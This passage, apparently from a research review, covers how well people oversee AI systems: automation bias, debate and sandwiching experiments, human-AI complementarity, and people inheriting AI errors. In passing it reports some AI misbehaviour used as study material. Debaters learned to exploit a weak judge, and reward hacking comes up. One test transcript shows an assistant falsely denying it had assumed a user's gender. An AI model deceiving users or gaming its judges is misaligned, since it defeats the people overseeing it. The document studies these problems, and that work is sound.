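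A teacher who left the harsh grade alone would be 3 points away from the fair one. On average, teachers ended up 1.4 points away when the label named a colleague and 1.6 when it named an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased this distance by 22% after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, while the raw averages differ by about 14%. For the lenient grade, the average distance was 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, and the difference was not significant.

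The label therefore mattered less than the presence of a proposed grade. The proposed grade was three points off, and the teachers' own grades were still about half that far or more from the fair grade, no matter who had supposedly made the error. Part of the remaining gap may be due to teachers grading on effort or circumstances as well as the number of right answers. The experiment can't provide a false-alarm rate because every proposed grade was wrong.

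The AI label made a difference only for harsh grades. Megalokonomou's explanation, given to Monash Business School in *AI blind spot*, is that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The paper's statistical analysis attributes most of the effect to teachers' ratings of the grader's ability. But the teachers gave those ratings after they had graded, and the paper also reports that they rated human graders as more able than AI ones in both versions, which fits poorly with this explanation.

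In the experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), the evidence against the AI built up case by case. Participants recruited online, who said they were medical doctors, treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to an experimental drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

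The first experiment had 105 physicians. Patients recovered 70% of the time with the drug and 20% without it, so its effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The second experiment had 118 physicians, and the drug was useless, since patients recovered 70% of the time with or without it.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Physicians' rating of effectiveness | True effectiveness |
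|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the labels look right. They treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, and the drug worked, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. In the second experiment, both groups recovered at the same rate whatever the physicians did, so their choices could not make the labels look right. The physicians still rated the drug as more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive, and as fairly effective for everyone.

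In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked participants how reliable the AI seemed and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how closely a physician's treatment decisions followed the labels.

Because the disease was invented, the physicians had no medical knowledge to check the labels against. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification may be sensible in that position, since medical training teaches doctors to work within established protocols. The effect may also have little to do with AI. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels they did not attribute to an AI. The experiments do show that a belief instilled at the start can persist through many contrary cases, so overseers can't count on experience to correct false beliefs they got from an AI.

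### Checking an AI's drafts

A draft can be wrong because of what it leaves out, even when no sentence in it looks false. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in response to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

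Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed each of the four errors, and 75% missed the one involving the child with diabetes. Only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so some of the others must have edited a draft and left its error in place. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

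Accurate advice about stomach viruses can still be dangerous for this child. To catch the error, a doctor had to read the parent's message, think of diabetes, and notice that the reply didn't mention it. The draft may have made this less likely by supplying a diagnosis first. Medical Economics gives no false-alarm rate. The doctors also didn't write replies from scratch for comparison, so it is unclear how many would have missed the diabetes without a draft.

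In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had received training in AI. One group had access to erroneous recommendations from a language model, and the other had access to error-free ones. Physicians in both groups could choose whether to use the model. Sánchez reports that the erroneous advice misled physicians despite their training.

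This comparison shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice. It can't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. It also doesn't measure the effect of their training, which would require a group of untrained physicians. Sánchez treats the evidence of harm from relying on AI, including this trial, as suggestive because it comes from single studies or from designs with gaps like these.

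### Paying people to think

People miss some AI errors because they don't stop to think. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the right answer is five.

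Participants rejected 20% of the AI's wrong answers under ordinary conditions and 42% when the researchers added incentives and feedback. The catch rate roughly doubled without any teaching, which suggests that many of the original misses came from a lack of effort. But participants still accepted 58% of the wrong answers, and few overseers get the same incentives and feedback at work, where nobody may find out for months whether an accepted output was correct.

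The puzzles test whether people stop to think rather than what they know. Anyone can check the price of the ball with simple arithmetic, so the task is closer to verification than to an implausibility check.

### Experts who gave their own scores first

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured the catch rate and the false-alarm rate on a task that called for professional judgement. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score and reasoning for each quality, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the alterations.

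The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and 10% of the 80 roughly correct scores. This gives a d′ of about 1.1, so they could tell good scores from bad ones to a useful degree. They caught larger errors more often, with rates of 29% for scores that were off by two points, 41% for three, and 55% for four. They also caught somewhat more undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

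About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were planted errors. If only one score in 20 were wrong, fewer than one in five of the experts' objections would be justified.

The experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. An expert who has already given a sound score should keep it when the AI's is wrong, so the low revision rate matters less than it might seem to. Of the revisions that followed a planted error, only about one in six moved towards the error and away from the correct score. Experts who failed to object to an error therefore usually didn't adopt it either.

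Like the forcing group in the heart-sound trial, these experts gave their own answers before they saw the AI's, but they stuck to them much more. Several differences might explain this. The experts were warned that the AI could be wrong, while the heart-sound participants were given a figure of 96% accuracy. The experts could choose whether to revise, but the heart-sound participants had to classify each recording a second time. People can also reasonably disagree more about a score for pacing than about whether a heart sound is normal. Dong and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's scores first, so their experiment can't show that answering first made the difference.

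The reference scores came from one researcher, who had read the AI's comments as well as the experts' ratings. Dong and colleagues also tried using averages of the experts' initial scores as the reference, and their measure of how well the experts distinguished good scores from bad hardly changed. But the experts often disagreed with each other, and on a scale this subjective, some apparent misses may be differences of opinion.

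### What makes an error stand out

The catch rate rose with the size of the error. Partial matching predicts this, since a score that is far off has less in common with the right one. Müller (2025) looked more directly at how people respond to odd and understandable mistakes in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants watched image sequences of people near railway tracks. A simulated AI was supposed to highlight everyone in view, and participants rated its performance from 0 to 100.

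The average rating was 95 when the AI highlighted everyone. It fell to 66 when the AI missed people who were hard to see, and to 54 when it missed people in plain sight. Participants judged implausible misses more harshly, but most of the penalty was for missing someone at all.

Where the missed person stood had a larger effect. The average rating was 36 when the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks just ahead of the train, and 82 when it missed someone far off and clear of the tracks. Participants had been told that the AI was only supposed to detect people and could not judge danger. How wrong an output feels therefore seems to depend on the consequences of the error as well as its strangeness. This may help an overseer who has time to pursue only a few doubts, but it could mislead someone who has to report how reliable a detector is.

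Müller's participants saw the original and highlighted images side by side and rated how serious the mistakes seemed. Their ratings don't measure how often people would notice such mistakes, and a railway inspector watching hours of video might overlook many of them.

Errors can be harder to notice when an output is long and well presented. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators and two analysts assess answers from four chatbots over three rounds. As the material became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency, structure and the presence of references, and accepted some well-formed wrong answers as credible. They also tended to conflate separate questions, such as whether an answer was correct and whether it was relevant.

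In the last round, the questions contained false premises. One asked about a summit on AI and democracy that had never taken place, and Google's Gemini described its outcomes and cited reputable sources about related topics. An evaluator who checked only whether the sources existed would have found nothing wrong. The five assessors all belonged to the research team, and Oliveira and colleagues don't report how often the assessors caught errors. The study therefore illustrates how surface cues can mislead people but doesn't measure how often they do.

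### What expertise buys

In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, without rejecting more of the correct ones. The difference was especially clear when the AI suggested a more suspicious category than the image warranted. On a measure of how strongly such suggestions influenced their ratings, the least experienced scored 4.0 and the most experienced 1.2.

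This advantage could come from knowing more or from holding on to what one knows. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, once with AI and once without. The AI marked an aneurysm on some scans that had none. Without the AI, the inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, the moderately experienced readers in 18, and the very experienced readers in 19. With the AI's false marks, the inexperienced readers fell to 7 and the moderately experienced readers to 14, while the very experienced readers stayed at 19.

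On these scans, the inexperienced readers were as good as the experts until the AI disagreed with them. Experience seems to have given the experts the confidence to keep a correct judgement. With only nine readers, one or two easily swayed people could have produced much of the difference, so the study needs repeating with a larger group.

Experience made no such difference in several of the other experiments. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of professional experience or of self-rated skill at listening to hearts, but their study had only 11 experienced physicians, so it could have missed a moderate one. Teaching experience didn't change how much the AI label affected the teachers in Greece. Under the harsh grade, the label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. In each comparison, it had little or no effect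 on the other teachers. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the estimates overlap.

These results may differ because experience helps only when people have practised the judgement they are being asked to make. A senior radiologist has sorted thousands of mammograms into the same categories the AI suggested. The physicians in the invented-disease experiments had years of practice, but none with that disease, and they made the same mistakes as members of the public. The teachers needed only to count the right answers, which left little for experience to improve. This explanation also fits Cantor and Marsh's finding that expertise helped graduate students in their own field.

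Experts can also give an AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report experiments in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent, which can make agreement between the two look like stronger evidence than it is. A person can make both mistakes, rejecting sound advice in one case and giving agreement too much weight in another.

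### Why a single session cannot show lost knowledge

These experiments measure something that the toy model left out. Call it *u*, the share of their relevant beliefs that overseers actually use. If *u* is the same for independent and AI-derived beliefs, the formula becomes

catch rate = *uk*(1 − *sc*).

To test whether people use their knowledge, researchers choose errors that participants should be able to recognise, so *k* is close to 1. Participants also learned most of what they needed before the experiment, from sources other than the AI, so *s* is close to 0. The catch rate is then roughly *u*. On this reading, the 44% in the teaching-video experiment suggests that the experts used a little under half of what they knew, although some may have lacked the knowledge to judge particular videos.

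A loss of independent knowledge would raise *s* or lower *k*, but these designs hold both almost constant. Dong and colleagues discarded planted errors that an expert could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. One video happened to contain such an error, with its narrator placing the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI system caught the mistake, but all 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge.

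Comparing junior and senior participants doesn't solve the problem, because they are different people who trained at different times. A junior radiologist who misses an error may never have learned to recognise it. The heart-sound trial repeatedly tested the same people's unaided accuracy and found no decline, but only over 40 recordings. Their confidence fell, which might eventually lead them to practise less, but the trial ended too soon to show this.

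To detect a loss, researchers would have to test people's unaided performance before they start using AI and again after months or years, and compare them with similar people who did not use it. Records of doctors' unaided work before and after AI arrived in their clinics come closer to this, but they usually lack a comparison group. Recording where participants learned each fact would also help, because two overseers with the same unaided test score may differ in how many of their beliefs came from the AI they are checking.

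## Scalable oversight experiments

People have to judge some AI outputs on subjects they never learned. Scalable oversight experiments recreate this situation with questions that experts have already answered.

Researchers call the usual design for these experiments *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'. Participants get a question, perhaps about contract law, and an AI model that knows more law than they do but still makes mistakes. They can question the model, read its arguments or look things up before choosing an answer. The researchers have the experts' answers, so they can count how many of the model's errors the participants accepted. A method that brings non-experts close to the experts' answers might also help experts judge a future model that knows more than they do.

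Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2022. Participants chatted with a language model and then answered multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, a reading test based on long stories. People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information, and Bowman and colleagues suggested this contributed to their success.

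### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found a simpler possible explanation. On the MMLU questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Participants who sent no messages did best. Each extra message was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of a correct answer. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If cross-examination had been exposing the model's errors, we would expect longer conversations to produce more correct answers.

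Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer if they didn't. This strategy can score higher than either the participant or the model alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. In a made-up example, a participant knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55%. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the participant knows the answer. Together they score 82% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7).

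Like the overseer in the toy model, the participant in this example catches every error on the questions they know and none on the others, so their catch rate is 40%. With a better model that correctly answers every question they know and 90% of the rest, the joint score rises to 94%, but the catch rate falls to zero because every remaining error is on a question the participant can't answer. The strategy therefore provides no meaningful oversight once the model is right about everything its user knows, even though the joint score is higher.

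The message counts are only indirect evidence, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, even if questioning the model helps. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy likely contributed to the original result.

On the reading test, the length of a conversation showed no relationship to its outcome. Participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story that was too long to read in that time. They could rarely have known an answer beforehand, so the strategy would have been of little use. Any benefit from the model must have come from something else, perhaps from checking what it said against parts of the story.

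### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language, and each had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with a model. The model alone was right 75% of the time and the people it assisted were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Another group, who first read AI-written arguments for both answers, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier, longer version of the paper, reports that the two-sided arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong. The two versions differ on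 whether the model was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but both are far behind current systems.

The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers worked through 48 questions. For each one, they:

1. estimated how likely each answer was to be right;
2. saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate;
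3. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using generative AI;
4. gave a final estimate.

Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants' final answers were correct 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, a difference that was not significant. They spent about 16 hours each on research and did no better than if they had accepted the model's answers.

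Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat in telling them apart. In their written explanations, many treated finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

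This reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose a participant thinks the AI is 75% likely to be right, and that 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer one time in five. If they find nothing, their confidence should rise, but only to 79%. Their average confidence in wrong answers should still fall, to about 63%, because searches that expose an error reduce confidence to zero. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose. Participants probably overestimated their chances of finding an error if there was one, although some may have trusted the AI too little at first and then corrected for that.

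Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Poor guidance also contributed. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for the 12 items GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants also couldn't always tell what counted as a contradiction in the subjects they were checking. One wrote that a legal question was too hard to settle by research and that they had leaned towards the AI because it is usually correct.

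The result applies to non-experts, two-option questions and a simple form of help, but it shows that verification can fail for much the same reason as an implausibility check. A reader who knows too little law to find an answer implausible may also know too little to recognise the page that refutes it.

### Debate before judges with mistaken beliefs

In a debate between two AI systems, one system argues against a wrong answer, so the judge doesn't have to come up with the counterarguments. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer assigned at random.

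Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared AI debate with a single AI adviser, using claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. The judges marked each claim true or false, questioned GPT-4o advisers over three rounds, and then answered again. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%. With a single adviser, it went from 61% to 60%.

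The sceptics' first answers were almost as accurate as the mainstream group's, so a judge's general outlook is a poor predictor of whether they were wrong about a particular claim. It is more useful to sort the single-adviser sessions by whether the judge's first answer agreed with the adviser.

| Judge's first answer | Rejected a wrong adviser | Rejected a right adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicted with the adviser | 49% | 25% |
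| Agreed with the adviser | 19% | 10% |

The middle column shows the catch rate, and the last column shows the false-alarm rate. Judges who started with the right answer rejected a wrong adviser about half the time, while those who started with the adviser's mistake did so in fewer than one session in five. In the toy model, the second group would never reject the adviser, but these judges could ask questions and read the adviser's evidence, and some changed their minds.

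This comparison roughly measures how much a shared error impairs an overseer's judgment. The judges' mistakes may not have come from AI, and the experiment did not assign their first answers. Claims that people misjudge at first may be harder to settle afterwards, which would explain part of the gap.

The sceptics kept a correct answer against a wrong adviser in 61% of sessions, compared with 40% for the mainstream judges. They rejected a right adviser who contradicted them only slightly more often, in 28% of sessions compared with 22%.

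The random assignment makes debate look better than it might in practice, because few people would keep using an adviser that is wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues report that judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a right adviser and 37% with a wrong one. If judges responded the same way to a better adviser, one that was right 70% of the time would bring them to the same accuracy as debate. One that was right 90% of the time would bring them to 79%, but they would still accept 63% of its errors. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that chose which answer to defend.

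A follow-up, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used newer models and less familiar subjects. It had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific question. Each participant judged only one debate, so nothing could carry over from an earlier one.

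Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51% before and 49% after). The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower. With two possible answers, judges who dropped a false belief and guessed would have averaged 50%. The debates evidently weakened mistaken beliefs, but many judges still ended up with the wrong answer.

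Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58%. They describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the change was far from statistically significant. An overseer who corrects one false belief may therefore still hold others that came with it.

Neither experiment trained the debaters to win. Training might make the wrong side more persuasive, and Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment raised the same worry about human feedback. Carro and colleagues review newer experiments that trained debaters directly. Wells and colleagues (2026) rewarded debaters for persuading a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less *reward hacking* (earning rewards in ways the developers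 did not intend) than a standard method based on AI feedback.

### Measuring who is right when the model is wrong

An overseer can correct a model only where the two make different mistakes. Researchers who study *human-AI complementarity* measure this difference by having people and models answer the same questions separately.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) compared 420 people with GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, science, long texts and deceptive AI behaviour. In the main analysis, the model was right on 69% of items. On 50% of items, most of the people who answered were right. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, or roughly three in ten of the model's errors.

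Even these answers may not have been fully independent of AI. Participants could use the internet and AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. A person who checked an answer with a chatbot could have picked up the same mistake GPT-5-mini made, which would make people look less useful as a check than they would be on their own.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in the summer of 2026, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including cultural facts, reasoning puzzles, unsafe plans for household robots and transcripts of possibly deceptive AI systems. Three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

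Let *A* = 1 when the model is right about an item and 0 when it is wrong, and let *H* do the same for the human answer. Shi and colleagues define three measures:

- *Opportunity* is P(*H* = 1, *A* = 0), the share of all items on which people are right and the model is wrong.
- *Risk* is P(*H* = 0, *A* = 1), the share of all items on which people are wrong and the model is right.
- *Conditional accuracy* is how often people are right given the model's result. It has two values, P(*H* = 1 | *A* = 0) for items the model gets wrong and P(*H* = 1 | *A* = 1) for items it gets right.

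If people overruled the model whenever they disagreed with it, their accuracy on the yes-or-no questions it got wrong would equal their catch rate. On questions with more options, their catch rate would be at least as high as their accuracy, as in the mammogram experiment. Their error rate on the questions the model got right would be their false-alarm rate.

Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and only Sonnet was right on 15.5% (the risk), so replacing all of Sonnet's answers with the human ones would have introduced slightly more errors than it fixed. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right on 78.0%.

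The toy model's assumption that independent beliefs never contain the AI's error is far from true here. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, and people were right on only 36.7% of those (12.7 / 34.7). If the errors had been unrelated, people would have been right on 62.5% of them, which was their overall accuracy. People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected from unrelated errors.

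Errors were more correlated between two models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash (0.60), than between people and a model (0.41). A less accurate checker can be more useful if it makes different mistakes. People were less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

People's corrections often drew on ordinary experience. In Shi and colleagues' robot tasks with explicitly named objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Xu and colleagues found that people were good at spotting manipulation and signs of everyday fraud in AI transcripts, whereas GPT-5-mini was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. Most adults have dealt with pushy salespeople or suspicious emails, so they can recognize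 such signs without having learned them from an AI.

### Help that costs people their corrections

The figures above are for people who had not seen the model's answer. An overseer has usually seen it, and may also get AI help checking it. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help.

In the first, Sonnet proposed up to three answers with a short argument for each. The answers appeared in random order, and raters did not see which one Sonnet preferred. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the others to the rater. Raters could change anything Gemini had filled in.

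| Help | Compared with | Right where the model was wrong | Right where the model was right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| Three proposed answers | Sonnet | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
| None | Gemini | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| Smaller questions | Gemini | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, and with the smaller questions it went up, but people were right about far fewer of the model's errors. The share of items on which they could have corrected Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Someone who monitored only the last column would conclude that the help was harmless or mildly useful.

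Raters who picked from a list of Sonnet's proposed answers seem to have found its preferred answer persuasive without knowing which one it was. When that answer was wrong and another on the list was right, they chose the right one only 11% of the time in a test of detecting lies by AI systems and 16% of the time in a test of choosing the better of two chatbot replies.

One lie-detection item shows how this can happen. An AI assistant was asked about a user's risk of eating disorders and gave an answer that presumed the user was male. It then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet proposed that the assistant had truthfully said it didn't know, and also offered the correct reading as an alternative. Two of the three assisted raters chose the first reading. The conversation was short and contained the whole contradiction,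 but an argument based on only half of it was enough to change their answer.

In another case, an AI trading agent disclosed an insider tip in its report to a manager. Unassisted raters correctly said that the report was not deceptive. All three assisted raters gave the model's answer, that it was deceptive, even though they were less confident on average than the unassisted raters.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are not causal. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so different kinds of people may have ended up in each. On the robot tasks, 11 people supplied all the unassisted ratings for 640 items, so a few unusually careful raters could have made a large difference. The assistants also had no web search, while the models in the comparison could search on two of the datasets. On one of those two, a fact-lookup test, the three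 proposed answers lowered human accuracy by 26 points. Some of the damage may therefore come from poor help, and a better assistant might reduce it.

Xu and colleagues saw a milder form of the same pattern. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on items where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17 points on items the model got right. On items the model got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. People had been right on only 28% of these items without help, so they had few correct answers to lose. They tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

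Splitting a task into smaller questions can also leave out what raters were meant to judge. Xu and colleagues tried this on 17 transcripts where raters had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini produced smaller questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether some gardening advice was correct, and none about the assistant's behaviour. It then combined the answers into a final verdict, which was wrong every time. Raters who know what manipulation looks like can't use that knowledge if none of the questions are about the assistant's behaviour.

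### Evidence without a verdict

Overseers can benefit from an AI's work without seeing its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by asking raters to judge whether sentences from Gemini's replies to users were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and given a verdict with a confidence score.

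Separate groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, and only 60.5% of the fact-checker's verdicts on them were right.

Raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations, not the AI fact-checker's verdict, were right 79% of the time when that verdict was right, compared with 71% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 62% without help. So they made fewer errors where the AI was right and caught at least as many of its mistakes. This was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

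Raters who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the AI was right (86%), but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Seeing a verdict with a confidence score also made raters worse when the AI was wrong, but seeing a verdict alone did not make them significantly worse. Showing the AI's arguments for both verdicts avoided this harm but did not help when the AI was right, possibly because raters ignored them.

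A likely reason is that raters shown a quotation must decide for themselves whether it supports the sentence, while raters shown a verdict with reasons can simply accept it. Many of the quotations may also have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Showing quotations wouldn't help if the AI had selected misleading evidence. The experiment also covered only sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure, and a confidently wrong AI might find quotations that all support its wrong conclusion.

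Rishub Jain led this project and the two by Xu, Shi and their colleagues, so the three projects' agreement that verdicts encourage over-reliance is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams. In the Lojban and law experiment, freelancers gathered their own evidence and still became more confident in wrong answers, but they had seen the AI's answer before they started.

Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Showing the evidence alone no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence scores now lowered accuracy overall.

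Jain and colleagues attribute the higher unassisted accuracy to practice. But nine of the ten groups in the earlier round had worked with some version of the AI fact-checker, so some raters may have learned from its searches and reasoning. Weaker raters may also have dropped out. The researchers did not compare raters who had practised with and without the AI, so the improvement can't be credited to either kind of practice.

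## Experiments on people who learn from AI

Learning a subject from an AI system may make people worse at catching that system's errors. Researchers could test this directly by teaching one group with an AI that makes systematic errors and another from an independent source, then asking both groups to check the AI's work. No published experiment appears to have done this. Requarth (2026) points out in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that nobody has tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing.

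The evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have measured whether people absorb an AI's errors, whether learners notice mistakes in what an AI teaches them, and how well people perform once they can no longer use the AI.

### The missing experiment

Suppose researchers write 60 facts about an invented family of drugs, so that no participant can know any of them beforehand. Half of the participants learn the facts from an AI tutor and half from a printed course. Both the tutor and the course come in two versions, one with errors about 12 facts (set A) and the other with errors about 12 different facts (set B), so everyone receives equally accurate lessons.

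Several weeks later, all participants check leaflets drafted by an AI that makes the set A errors and also makes errors about 12 facts that everyone learned correctly (set C). The other leaflets are correct.

If participants remember 80% of their lessons and use half of what they remember, the toy model predicts the following results.

| Leaflet | Flagged by people who learned the set A errors | Flagged by people who learned the set B errors |
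|---|---|---|
| Repeats a set A error (catch rate) | 0% | 40% |
| Contains a set C error (catch rate) | 40% | 40% |
| Is correct about a set B fact (false-alarm rate) | 0% | 40% |

Real results would be less tidy, because people guess and sometimes notice that two facts don't fit together. But the design would separate the effect of gaining false beliefs from the effect of lacking true ones. False beliefs would reduce catches only in set A. If people also learned less from the tutor than from the printed course, they would miss more set C errors too.

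A quiz shortly before the checking task would record what each participant believed about every fact. Researchers could then tell whether someone who missed an error already believed it, had no opinion, or knew the right answer and failed to use it.

Experiments with invented facts can't show whether people lose knowledge they already had. Finding that out would require randomly assigning experienced professionals to work with or without AI and testing them before and after. Nobody should teach a working pharmacist false doses, so this experiment would have to rely on mistakes the AI makes anyway.

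### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

The closest published work tests whether people keep making an AI's errors when they work without it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked participants to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of dark and light cells. Half learned that a sample with more dark cells than light was positive, and half learned the reverse. Everyone had to pass a short practice test on their rule.

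Some participants then saw the cells in each sample together with a label supposedly from an AI. The labels were correct except on samples with 40% dark cells, where they were always wrong. The second experiment had 199 participants and the third had 197.

| Experiment | Group | Errors on the 40% samples, first phase | Errors on the 40% samples, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
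| 2 | No AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its error after the labels disappeared. General carelessness doesn't explain this, because their error rates on most other samples were close to zero. In the third experiment, they also tended to carry the error over to five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. On average, they sorted 3.7 of the five in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet used the AI.

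Afterwards, 58% of the AI group in the second experiment and 81% of all participants in the third said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. Practising alone first didn't protect people either. Those who began without the AI made few errors until the labels appeared, and then made as many as the other group had.

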